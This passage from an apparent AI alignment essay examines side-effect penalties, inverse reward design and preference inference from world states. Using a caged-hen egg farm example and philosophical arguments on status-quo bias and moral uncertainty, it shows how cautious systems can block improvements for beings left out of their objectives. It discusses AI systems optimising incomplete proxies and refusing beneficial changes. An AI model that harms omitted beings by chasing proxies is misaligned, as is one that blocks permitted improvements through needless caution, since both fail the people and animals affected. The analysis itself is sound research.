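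The result held in later studies in the same work, including with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the models were given different tasks. A model acting as an office assistant has a request to fulfil, and any plausible action looks like progress. In a dilemma, the model is advising on whether to intervene at all, and advising against it is an acceptable answer.

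A bias towards inaction might protect a pond if a farmer asked whether to drain it. It would work against hens if the farmer asked whether to let them out of their cages, and so would a tendency to say "no". If the farmer asked instead whether to leave the hens in their cages, the two biases would conflict, and what happened to the hens could depend on how the question was worded.

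## When does keeping things as they are harm those left out?

On the egg farm, avoiding change protects the frogs but also keeps the hens in their cages. It protects an omitted feature only if the present state is good for that feature, which depends on who shaped that state and what they wanted. Shah and colleagues assume that people have already optimised their surroundings for themselves, but this gives no reason to think the hens are well off, because people arranged the farm for eggs and profit. The derivation, farm figures and tests of three methods that follow are original analysis, not results from the papers on those methods.

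### Three barns

Suppose a hen's comfort depends on the temperature of her barn, and the AI system has no feature for her comfort. She loses 1 point of comfort when the barn is one degree from her ideal temperature, 4 points at two degrees and 25 points at five. The table shows how her comfort changes when the temperature moves by one degree.

| Barn today | One degree warmer | One degree colder | Average |
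|---|---|---|---|
| At the hen's ideal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Five degrees too cold | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Five degrees too cold, heating off | +9 | Impossible | +9 |

In the first barn, the farmer chose the temperature to suit the hens, so any change makes them worse off. In the second, the farmer chose it to keep the eggs fresh. A change there can help or harm the hens depending on its direction, so the effects of random changes nearly cancel out. In the third, the farmer turned the heating off to save money. The barn can't get any colder, so any change in temperature helps the hens.

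The same pattern holds for other omitted values. If d is a small change in the state, its effect on the value is roughly

slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

At the best point for those left out, the slope is zero and the curvature is negative, so a change in either direction makes them worse off. Elsewhere, the slope usually has a larger effect than the curvature, and whether that effect is a gain or a loss depends on the direction of the change. At a floor, where they can't be any worse off, the only possible changes are improvements.

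The second term matters more as changes get larger. If the temperature in the second barn moved ten degrees up or down at random, the hens would lose either nothing or 200 points, an average of 100. So there is some reason to avoid very large random changes even where nobody considered the hens.

The third barn resembles the end point of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Businesses were maximising incomplete measures of value long before AI. Where they have already reduced an excluded being's welfare to the minimum, a new system can't reduce it further. But that limit applies to each hen, and a system could still increase the number of hens living at the minimum.

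A system also chooses changes that raise its proxy reward rather than making them at random. If crowding hens sells more eggs, those changes will tend to hurt the hens wherever their conditions can still get worse. The chance of harm therefore has to be estimated for the changes the system would actually make.

### Weighing harm against improvement

Suppose an unfamiliar change has a probability p of harming omitted features by an amount H, and a probability q of improving them by an amount B. Avoiding the change serves those features only if

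p × H > q × B

On the farm, the cages harm the hens by 100 points a year, and the system's reward doesn't count this harm. A reform could reduce that harm by 80 points. The reform could also go wrong, leaving the hens no better off and causing 20 points of uncounted harm elsewhere, perhaps to the pond. If these are the only two outcomes, the probability of success, q, is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reform goes wrong. Avoiding the reform is then better only if 20p is greater than 80(1 − p), which means the reform must be more than 80% likely to go wrong.

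| Possible harm | Possible improvement | Avoidance pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 80 | 0.4% |

The last row shows why caution is attractive when a change could cause a disaster. The first row is more typical of a bad starting point, where there is a lot to gain and little left to lose. If the reform were certain to recover the 80 points and risked losing only 20, it would be justified however likely the harm was.

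Delaying an improvement to a barn harms the hens that die before it is made, even if people can still make it later. According to *Chickens and Eggs* (2026), a monthly report from the US Department of Agriculture, farms sold 13.7 million laying hens for slaughter in June 2026, and another 9.7 million died or disappeared from the flock for other reasons. A year at that rate would remove about three-quarters of the country's 377 million layers, so a reform delayed by a year would come too late for most of the hens that needed it.

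The system can't check this condition, since p, q, H and B all concern things missing from its model. Its designers have to judge whether the condition holds when they decide how cautious to make the system.

### Cages in inverse reward design

Caution harms the hens only if the system would otherwise have freed them. Suppose a supermarket offers to pay more for cage-free eggs, so removing the cages would raise the system's proxy reward by 2. Suppose also that the system has a feature for caging, which is 1 with cages and 0 without. This gives inverse reward design a better chance than if that feature were omitted.

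If every barn in training had cages, the weight on caging stays at its prior, like the weight on lava in the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Assume the candidate weights are −100, 0 and +100. The table shows how the worst score for each choice depends on the reference point.

| Reference point | Keep cages | Remove cages | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 2 | Remove |
| Starting state | 0 | −98 | Keep |
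| Training totals | 0 | −98 | Keep |
| Other available plans | −102 | −98 | Remove |

When the system measures plans against training totals, the familiar practice of caging scores zero under every candidate, while removing the cages looks dangerous because one candidate counts caging as valuable in itself. When the system compares each plan with the other available plans, it removes the cages, but only because of the supermarket's 2 extra points for cage-free eggs. If cage-free eggs earned 2 points less, the system would keep the cages.

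If the designer deletes the +100 candidate, removing the cages scores at least 2 more than keeping them under both remaining candidates, so the system now removes them with any of these reference points. But to delete that candidate, the designer has to decide that caging could not be good in itself. That is a moral judgement about hens, and a designer who had never thought about them would have no reason to make it.

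The hens fare worse if training included a cage-free barn and the designer's proxy led the system to choose cages. Suppose cages earned 4 points more than the barn, before counting any weight on caging. A good designer would probably write a proxy that leads to cages if the candidate gave caging a weight of 0. If the weight were −10, only a tenth of the hens' actual loss, that choice would be about 400 times less likely (with β = 1 and two options). The system would therefore infer that the designer had considered caging and approved of it. Wider testing usually makes a system safer, but here it would make the system more confident that the cages are harmless.

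### Cages as evidence of what people want

RLSP, which infers preferences from the state of the world, inferred that Alice wanted apples because she had done the work of picking them. Cages also take work and money, so the same reasoning can make it seem that the farmer wants cages for their own sake.

Suppose the farmer has lost 2 points a year maintaining the cages for the last three years, and could have removed them. The farmer might like caging in itself (+3), be indifferent to it (0) or dislike it (−3), and the system starts with equal probabilities for all three. It treats the farmer as approximately rational, as is usual in RLSP. In one version, its model leaves out the 4 points a year that cages add to egg profits.

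| Farmer's attitude to caging | Posterior without egg profits | Posterior with egg profits |
|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 99.6% | 58% |
| Indifferent | 0.4% | 41% |
| Dislikes it | Almost 0% | 1% |

If the system's model leaves out profits, the system will infer with near certainty that the farmer likes caged hens, which would give it a reason to put cages in the next barn too. Including profits removes most of that certainty, because they are enough to explain the cages.

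But the better model still gives only a 1% chance that the farmer dislikes caging, and this may be accurate. A farmer who keeps hens in cages for profit evidently doesn't mind it enough to give up the money. RLSP learns the preferences of the people who arranged the farm, so it can work as intended and still give the system no reason to help the hens.

### The penalty for opening a cage

Suppose an AI system with an impact penalty works for a farmer who keeps hens in cages. Whatever the farmer wants, the system incurs no penalty for leaving the hens there, however much they suffer, but it may incur one for letting them out. The size of that penalty depends on which version the system uses.

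Suppose the farm has only two states, hens caged and hens free. Opening the cages takes 10 steps, and catching the hens again takes 50. Or the system could use those 10 steps to release the hens and scrap the cages, so that nobody could put the hens back. The table shows the penalty under relative reachability, with a discount factor of 0.99 in the discounted cases.

| Version | Open the cages | Scrap the cages |
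|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0 | 0.50 |
| Discounting, losses only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Discounting, all changes | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The version without discounting does not penalize the system for opening the cages, because the system could still return the hens to them. This version is a serious option because, with an inaction baseline, it was among the best performers in the tests in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. But under all three versions, the penalty is higher for a lasting reform than for one that the next owner could easily reverse. If removing the cages is worth 2 to the system, a penalty weight above 4 is enough to stop it from scrapping them.

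The same penalty would protect hens on a farm that had already given up cages. If caging them again would raise profits by 2 but be hard to reverse because it required an expensive building project, a high enough penalty would keep them uncaged. Two identical systems with the same penalty could therefore have opposite effects on two flocks, depending only on whether the hens were caged when the systems were introduced.

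### Farmed animals today

Caged and cage-free egg farms are both common in the United States. USDA estimates that farms kept an average of 311.6 million hens for table eggs in June 2026, and a separate USDA report (2026) puts the cage-free flock that month at 148.8 million. That leaves about 163 million hens, or 52%, in cages, though the two series may not match exactly. A system that kept every farm as it is would protect nearly half of these hens from cages and keep the rest in them.

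The worldwide numbers are much larger. Using data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* counts more than 85.4 billion land animals slaughtered in 2023, 1.79% more than in 2022. That is about twice the growth rate of the human population. Our World in Data (2024) notes that the official total leaves out some deaths, including those of male chicks killed by the egg industry.

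Slaughter figures don't measure suffering, and people disagree about how much an animal's suffering matters. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, argues that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and that the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. The first of the four premises behind avoiding change is that the present is already fairly good for what the system omits. If *Better Futures* is even roughly right, that premise is false for a very large group of excluded beings.

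### Wrongs that nobody has recognised

Designers already know about caged hens and could add them to a system's features, but Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that there are probably other great wrongs that nobody has identified. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, closer to death or slavery than to an insult, that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility.

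Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought were right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams doubts that the present generation is the first to have no such blind spots. The first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and he notes that his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

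His second argument would apply even if every cause a reader now supports had won. A society can be catastrophically wrong in many separate ways, including about who has moral standing, whom it imprisons and what it owes to the poor or to future generations. Suppose that for each of 15 independent questions, we are 95% confident that we are not catastrophically wrong. The chance that we avoid catastrophic error on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong about at least one.

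That figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 15 had a single cause, such as too narrow a view of who counts, and always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 5%. If no two could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams considers his figures conservative, because a full list would be much longer and many possible errors exclude each other. For instance, a society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

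In one of his examples, if pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing 100 million pigs a year for food in the United States is comparable to killing a million people. He also says it is possible that neither animals nor fetuses matter morally, in which case the catastrophe might be a different practice.

Williams assumes that there are moral truths people can be wrong about. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a web post defending him, accepts that people in 100 years may judge today's society catastrophic, but objects that there is "no one true reference frame". If correct, this objection would undermine the claim that a hidden wrong exists. But the cages would still be bad for hens, and the condition for avoiding change would still apply for anyone who gives the hens' interests some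 weight.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) offers a more damaging reply, that if we could be badly wrong about almost anything, we could also be wrong about how to improve. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and a society that can change quickly. But according to the blog post, a free market in moral ideas could spread bad ones if people are biased towards certain errors, and many revolutionaries have led their societies into ruin. If there are instead a few moral certainties, the post expects reform to be more conservative than Williams suggests. One such certainty, it suggests, is that reducing suffering matters more than increasing joy. On the egg farm, though, even that principle could support a large change, because getting the hens out of their cages would reduce their suffering.

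Williams's argument gives a reason to doubt that the present is good for omitted features, but not a reason to think that unguided change would improve it. He says that until people recognise a wrong, they can only make random changes, which are as likely to make things worse as better. This makes p and q equal in the condition above, so the choice depends on the sizes of the possible harm and improvement. For the hens, the possible improvement outweighs the possible harm by 80 to 20, which favours reform. These sizes are unknown for a wrong that nobody has identified.

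### Leaving reform to people

Defenders of these methods can reply that the aim is to keep a system from causing new damage as it works, and to leave people to decide what else should change, including whether to free the hens. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* is about how to stop systems from disrupting their surroundings unnecessarily while they perform a task, and it does not present its penalty as a complete solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be key to correcting badly specified rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with the preferences it has inferred, and ask her what she wants.

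There are good reasons to leave reform to people rather than the system. A system with no feature for the hens' welfare could help them only by accident, while people who campaign for hens can gather evidence, argue in public and answer for their mistakes. People also disagree about which changes would be reforms. Forethought lists groups who would each see the present as a catastrophe for a different reason: cosmopolitans because of restrictive immigration policies, conservatives because of falling marriage and birth rates, and socialists because of extreme inequality. A system that acted on one of these views without being asked would impose it on everyone else.

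An impact penalty also allows reforms that people explicitly request. If the farm's owner makes removing the cages worth 50 points and the penalty weight is 10, the penalty for removing them is 5 points, so the system removes them. The defence is strongest in cases like this, where someone recognises the harm and can order a remedy.

The hens have no such power. If the system asks about the cages, it asks the farmer who installed them, whose answer RLSP may already have inferred correctly. Leaving reform to people therefore means relying, at first, on those who left the hens out. Others might persuade or compel the farmer to change, but they have no say over the system's reward.

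Caution can also block improvements that would have happened without anyone at the farm caring about hens. The supermarket's offer made removing the cages profitable, so a system that simply maximised its proxy would have accepted it. The cautious system turned down the 2-point gain because the change was large or unfamiliar, which left the hens worse off than they would have been under the system it was meant to improve on.

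A cautious system can still make things worse. The US table-egg flock grew by 5% in the year to June 2026, from 296 million hens to 312 million. Suppose a farmer with three caged barns asks for a fourth. A system that stays close to familiar behaviour would fill it with cages too, adding to the harm through its own actions. An impact penalty would do better here, because a new barn is itself a large change.

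Williams imagines a whole society trying to avoid guilt by minimising its impact on the world. People would do only what they needed to survive and would avoid anything with lasting effects. He accepts that this might reduce their chance of committing something like murder or slavery, but rejects the approach because they would fail in any duty to make the world better and would learn nothing, leaving their children as ignorant as they were.

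This objection is weak against a single cautious system, because its owner can go on learning and helping others. It becomes stronger as such systems take over more of a society's work, because more of the changes people want would depend on them. A penalty on lasting change would then act rather like the rigid constitutions that Williams criticises. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery.

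Forethought raises a similar question about *digital beings*, meaning possible future software whose interests matter morally. If people treat them as property, as they treat software now, that arrangement could become the status quo before anyone knows whether it is wrong. Forethought also describes the opposite mistake, in which digital beings receive full voting rights, soon outnumber people and control society. An AI system that resisted lasting changes would make it harder for a society to make either mistake, but also harder to correct one it had already made.

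## Is favouring the status quo a reasonable response to moral uncertainty?

People who are unsure what matters morally still have to act. If Williams is right that some great wrong is probably going unnoticed, one response is to disturb the world as little as possible until we know more. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have defended versions of this response. Some favour existing arrangements in general, while others only advise against changes that nobody can undo. These policies differ because some changes are easy to reverse and some existing arrangements do permanent damage.

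### Waiting to learn more

Suppose a farmer can drain a pond this year or put off the decision until next year. A drained pond brings in 3 units a year. The farmer thinks there is a 20% chance that frogs matter morally, in which case losing them does 10 units of harm a year, and an 80% chance that they don't matter at all. Draining is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit a year on average. The table shows the expected value of each plan over two years.

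| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then drain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, learn whether frogs matter, then decide | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the farmer will learn by next year whether frogs matter, waiting is the best plan. In the 80% of cases where they don't matter, the farmer drains the pond a year late and gains 3. In the other 20%, the farmer leaves the pond alone. A farmer who ignored the possibility of learning would compare the first two rows and drain the pond at once.

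Arrow and Fisher introduced this argument into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Economists call the benefit of learning while the pond is still there *quasi-option value*, which here is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. The OECD lists uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn more as its three conditions. Irreversibility is essential because if the farmer could restore the pond and its frogs next year at no cost, the best plan would be to drain it now and refill it if frogs turned out to matter, for a total of 3.4.

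When the uncertainty is moral, it is doubtful that waiting will give us a chance to learn. A farmer who waits a year will find out the price of eggs, but may know no more about whether frogs matter. If the chance of learning is r, waiting is worth 1 + 1.4r, so it is better than draining the pond only if r is above 71%. The threshold falls when the consequences last longer. If the pond would otherwise survive for ten years after next year's decision, a 7% chance of learning before that decision is enough.

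Waiting also has no value to someone who is certain that frogs don't matter, since nothing they expect to learn would change their decision. The argument can protect beings who have no say only if the person deciding thinks there is some chance that they matter.

Delay can do permanent harm too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A farmer might therefore wait before building a cage-free barn. Suppose the barn costs 6 units and spares the hens suffering worth 8 units a year on the same scale, and there is an 80% chance that their suffering matters. If waiting a year would settle whether it does, the farmer has a 20% chance of avoiding a wasted 6 units, which is worth 1.2. But waiting also leaves the hens in cages for that year, an expected loss of 6.4 units that cannot be recovered.

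Real decisions are rarely all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modification when development can be partial. The farmer could learn without leaving everything alone, for example by draining one pond out of ten and studying what happens.

Option value supports avoiding irreversible changes where learning is likely and delay has few drawbacks. It gives no reason to avoid a change that people can easily reverse, and it counts against continuing a practice that does permanent harm.

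### Tradition as evidence

A broader argument treats lasting practices as evidence of what is right. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, thought each person's own stock of reason was small. He wanted people to draw instead on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". If many people over many generations have accepted a practice, one uncertain person should hesitate before rejecting it, even if the change would be easy to undo.

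The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, examines this idea as a guide for judges deciding which unwritten rights a constitution protects. He connects it with the *Condorcet jury theorem*. If people vote independently on a question and each has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

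Applying the theorem to a tradition assumes that the people who kept it up were judging the question we now face. Sunstein doubts that they usually were. He imagines a country that has long let couples have as many children as they like, but adopts a limit of three in 2050. The tradition arose in different circumstances, so it may be little help in deciding whether the limit is justified. Similarly, generations of people who kept a few hens in a yard didn't thereby endorse keeping thousands in cages.

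The theorem also implies that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong majority view. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is wrong about 98% of the time. Condorcet blamed prejudice for judgements that are worse than chance, whereas Burke thought prejudices contained hidden wisdom. People who all benefit from cheap eggs may share a bias about hens, and adding more of these people would then make the majority more likely to be wrong.

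Finally, the people who follow a tradition must have judged it independently. Sunstein discusses what the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the *Burkean paradox*, that people who follow a tradition because they trust the wisdom of those before them add no judgement of their own. If 90 of the 101 people copy whatever most of the other 11 decided, the majority is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%.

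A defender of tradition can reply that people would stop copying a practice once they saw that it was harmful or pointless. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument that long-lived practices probably serve a valuable function. Sunstein accepts that practices sustained only by copying are fragile, but notes that people may keep up an unpopular practice to protect their reputations.

The reply is weaker still when the people who suffer from a practice cannot end it. Sunstein's clearest example is slavery. Many people lived under it, but the enslaved did not choose it, so their numbers are no evidence in its favour. He makes the same point about sex and disability discrimination that the law imposed or encouraged.

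The law article *We (Who Are Not) the People* shows how exclusion can also distort the written record. A right could be missing from the text because white men in the early United States saw no need to write down what everyone already respected in their case, or because those who wrote it ignored or rejected the interests of groups with no representation.

Animals have never taken part in forming human traditions, so the long history of farming them is poor evidence that they don't mind it or don't matter. A tradition can still be evidence that animals matter if it requires people to sacrifice something, as the farmer's long ditch did. For example, it would be evidence if a village had gone hungry for centuries rather than fish its pond.

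Sunstein considers the most promising defence of tradition to be a more modest one, that traditions may be mediocre but judges may do even worse if they rely on their own ideas of liberty. Whether this is true depends on how good the traditions and the judges are. Sunstein doubts that it holds for American courts, and would let them reject some traditions while usually respecting democratic decisions. The US Supreme Court has gone further towards tradition. According to Sunstein's *Dobbs and the Travails of Due Process Traditionalism* (2024), the Court's *Dobbs* decision on abortion protects unwritten rights only if tradition supports them and they are essential to "ordered liberty".

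This argument comes closer than the others to supporting a general preference for the status quo, because it applies to both reversible and irreversible changes. But it is strongest for practices that the people affected were free to reject.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Another reason to leave things alone is that doing harm may be worse than allowing it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes a case in which you can save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Many people would find this wrong, partly because you have a special duty to your mother and partly because you would be killing one person to avoid letting two die. If a third stranger held the lifebuoy, only the second reason would remain. Anyone who still refused to take it would be treating a death they cause as more than twice as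 bad as a death they allow.

This view can rule out reforms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. Suppose a change on the egg farm has an even chance of reducing the hens' suffering by 80 points or of causing 20 points of new harm. Its expected benefit is 40 and its expected harm is 10. Someone who weighs harm done more than four times as heavily as suffering left in place would reject the change.

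Critics regard this extra weight as a mistake, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Someone who can't decide between the two views might average them. If they give a 50% chance to a weight of 5 and a 50% chance to a weight of 1, the average is 3, and the reform goes ahead. Someone who is uncertain about the distinction between doing and allowing therefore has a reason to give it less weight than its defenders do.

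Even if the distinction between doing and allowing harm is given full weight, it doesn't match the distinction between changing things and keeping them the same. Hens on an egg farm stay caged only because someone locks the cages, feeds the hens and replaces those that die. A farmer who does this is harming the hens every day, so the rule against doing harm requires the farmer to stop. Only a passer-by could leave the hens caged and claim merely to have allowed the harm. An employee or an AI system that runs the barn is in much the same position as the farmer.

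The rule forbids the farmer to drain the pond but requires much less of him when a neighbour's pump is emptying it anyway. Penalties with an inaction baseline make a similar distinction. The rule covers the hens and frogs even if they have no say, because harm to them counts whoever made the arrangements, but it protects them only from harm by the person who follows it.

### The reversal test

All of these arguments depend on judgements about consequences, and people may judge the status quo too kindly. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, and labelled one as the group's current service. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable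 service that the other group received. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test for it applies to anything that can vary by degrees:

1. Take a proposed change that someone thinks would have bad consequences overall.
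2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.

Bostrom and Ord argue that people who oppose changing something in either direction should explain why its present level is best. If they have no good explanation, we have reason to suspect bias. Their main example is a safe treatment that raises human intelligence. Many people who expect it to do more harm than good would also oppose lowering intelligence, so they must think that the present level is about right. Bostrom and Ord find this unlikely without an explanation, because only a few of the many possible levels could be better than the levels just above and below them.

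They accept several kinds of explanation:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution has probably set the size of the human heart close to its best value relative to the body.
- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain.
- **Risk.** A change might be unwise if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the results could also be better than expected.
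- **Person-affecting ethics.** On some views, we have no general duty to create people with better lives, only to benefit those who exist or will exist whatever we decide.

Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these is enough to reject the intelligence treatment. They do accept the argument from transition costs against making everyone four inches taller, because the change would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles and have no obvious benefit.

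The test could apply to the space each hen has on the egg farm. If a farmer thinks that both more space and less would be worse, a good explanation may be that the present amount earns the most money. But that explains why it is best for the farmer, not why it would be best for the hens. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution, which favours traits that help creatures reproduce even when those traits make their lives worse.

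Bostrom and Ord's test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. It also applies less naturally to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to abolish cages. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modification, that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way of answering it, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think.

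Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends status quo bias, suggesting that the emotions behind it probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be a reason for people to trust these emotions about their own lives, but it is a weak reason to trust them about hens, since whatever made them useful to our ancestors had nothing to do with hens' welfare.

### The double reversal test

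Bostrom and Ord's second test is meant to deal with transition costs and risk. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and most people would want to use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether we should then poison the water again to keep intelligence at its current level.

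It would be absurd to poison the water again to stop intelligence from rising. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise then, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no one had ever poisoned the water, because both paths lead to the same level of intelligence.

Using the therapy preserves the status quo relative to a starting-state baseline, and letting the poison disappear preserves it relative to an inaction baseline. A person who favours the status quo in both senses ends up accepting a large change.

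The same test works for a barn that is five degrees too cold for the hens. If their discomfort is the square of the difference in degrees from the ideal temperature, it starts at 25 points. A cold spell that lowers the temperature by another five degrees raises it to 100, and a heater that adds five degrees brings it back to 25. When the cold spell ends, the heater keeps the barn at the ideal temperature and the discomfort falls to zero. Nobody who cared about the hens would cool the barn again, which suggests that the heater would have been a good idea even before the cold spell. A farmer who kept the barn cold to preserve the eggs might well cool it, so the result of the test depends on whose interests count.

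It also doesn't deal with transition costs as fully as Bostrom and Ord suggest. Suppose the heater costs 40 points. It is worth buying in the cold spell, when it prevents 75 points of discomfort, and nobody has a reason to cool the barn afterwards. Without the cold spell, it would have prevented only 25 points, less than it costs. The money is already spent by the second decision, so refusing to reverse the change doesn't show that the change was worth its original price. This matters little for Bostrom and Ord's therapy, which they assume is affordable, but it could matter for expensive reforms.

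### Keeping what is already valuable

The reversal tests assume that replacing something with something better is always an improvement. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, rejects this and defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing for being that particular thing, or for its relation to them, and not only for the amount of value it contains. Cohen adds that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

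Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. The new children may be just as good, but they don't make up for losing the first ones. Cohen takes a similar attitude to works of art, institutions and ways of life.

Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a rule. Something worth x should give way to something worth y only if

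y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing receives. If a pond is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, a replacement has to be worth more than 13. A farmer who offered to dig a slightly better pond elsewhere would not have a good enough reason to drain this one.

Nebel uses this view to answer Bostrom and Ord. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence may think that either change would destroy something valuable, such as our present ways of life. That is a reason to keep the present level even if it isn't the best one. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may still be stronger.

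Bader finds the rule unstable. Suppose two replacements for the pond are available, worth 12 and 14. Only the one worth 14 justifies replacing the original. But if someone wrongly chooses the one worth 12, that pond now exists and gets its own extra weight of 3, so under the rule nobody should correct the mistake by replacing it with the better one. Bader suggests treating existing things as having a status that people should respect, instead of giving them additional value.

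Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's examples can be explained without a special bias. An old building may be more valuable than a new one because of its history. That explanation would justify protecting a historic pond but perhaps not an ordinary one.

The more serious difficulty in applying Cohen's principle to caged hens is that it protects valuable things, while the status quo also contains bad ones. Nebel says that in cases of injustice or harm, keeping the status quo preserves "bearers of disvalue". Bader asks whether there should then be an opposite bias, in favour of getting rid of bad things that exist. He shows that such a bias could make things steadily worse through a series of apparent improvements. With an extra weight of 3, an existing evil of −10 counts as −13, so replacing it with an evil of −12 looks like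 an improvement. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with an evil of −14 looks like another improvement.

A practice can also stay the same by constantly replacing the things within it. If each hen is valuable in herself, an egg farm that kills and replaces its flock treats hens as interchangeable, which is what Cohen objects to. His principle would then favour keeping the hens alive and changing the farm.

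Being used to a bad arrangement doesn't necessarily make it good for those who live under it. Nebel discusses the economist Amartya Sen's examples of a beggar without hope and a dominated housewife, who may come to want no more than they have, and argues that such preferences don't show what is good for them, because domination gives them strong reasons to want something else. If a hen that had never left her cage hesitated at an open door, that would be similarly weak evidence that the cage was good for her.

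Cohen's view supports keeping some things even when change is possible and would be better, including things that matter to no one with a vote. But it supports a general preference for the status quo only if most of what a change would remove is valuable.

### Precaution against every risk

A person who is still unsure may fall back on precaution and avoid anything that might do serious harm. A strong version of this rule requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that this version gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden.

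A strict rule against risk can count against both changing a policy and keeping it. A country that gives up nuclear power because of the danger of an accident might burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Sunstein also discusses a proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred, and would have cost over $200 million a year. Large costs can themselves damage people's health, so the rule counts against the new limit as well as the old one.

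Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel a loss relative to the status quo more keenly than a benefit they never receive, and they tend to see nature as safe. On the egg farm, someone might worry that hens would catch diseases outside their cages and overlook the harm the cages already do. If both risks count, the principle forbids both releasing the hens and keeping them caged.

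An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that the strong principle isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. A version limited to such damage is closer to the argument from option value, but it doesn't always favour the status quo, because an existing practice may threaten such damage.

Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle. One document he discusses, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to moral uncertainty, this is often an argument for change. The United States has about 163 million caged hens, so even a 1% chance that their suffering matters is equivalent, in expectation, to 1.6 million hens whose suffering certainly matters. Uncertainty about whether hens matter would then be a poor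 reason to postpone a cheap improvement to their lives.

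## How could a cautious system still allow improvement?

A cautious system can block even a cheap improvement to hens' lives. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution, a person keeps updating the proxy, but that person must understand the value of every attribute. Other researchers have looked for less demanding ways to decide which changes to allow. Hens and frogs are a hard test for these proposals because the animals can't answer a system's questions and may be missing from its list of features.

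### Asking permission

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide features into those the system may change, those it must leave alone, and those it has no instructions about. The system may change a feature in the third group only if its user agrees, and it can ask about up to k of these features at once.

To choose its question, the system works out the best plan for each possible set of permissions and ignores any feature that none of these plans would change. It then looks for the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the largest possible value of

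(score of some other plan) − (best score available after the answer)

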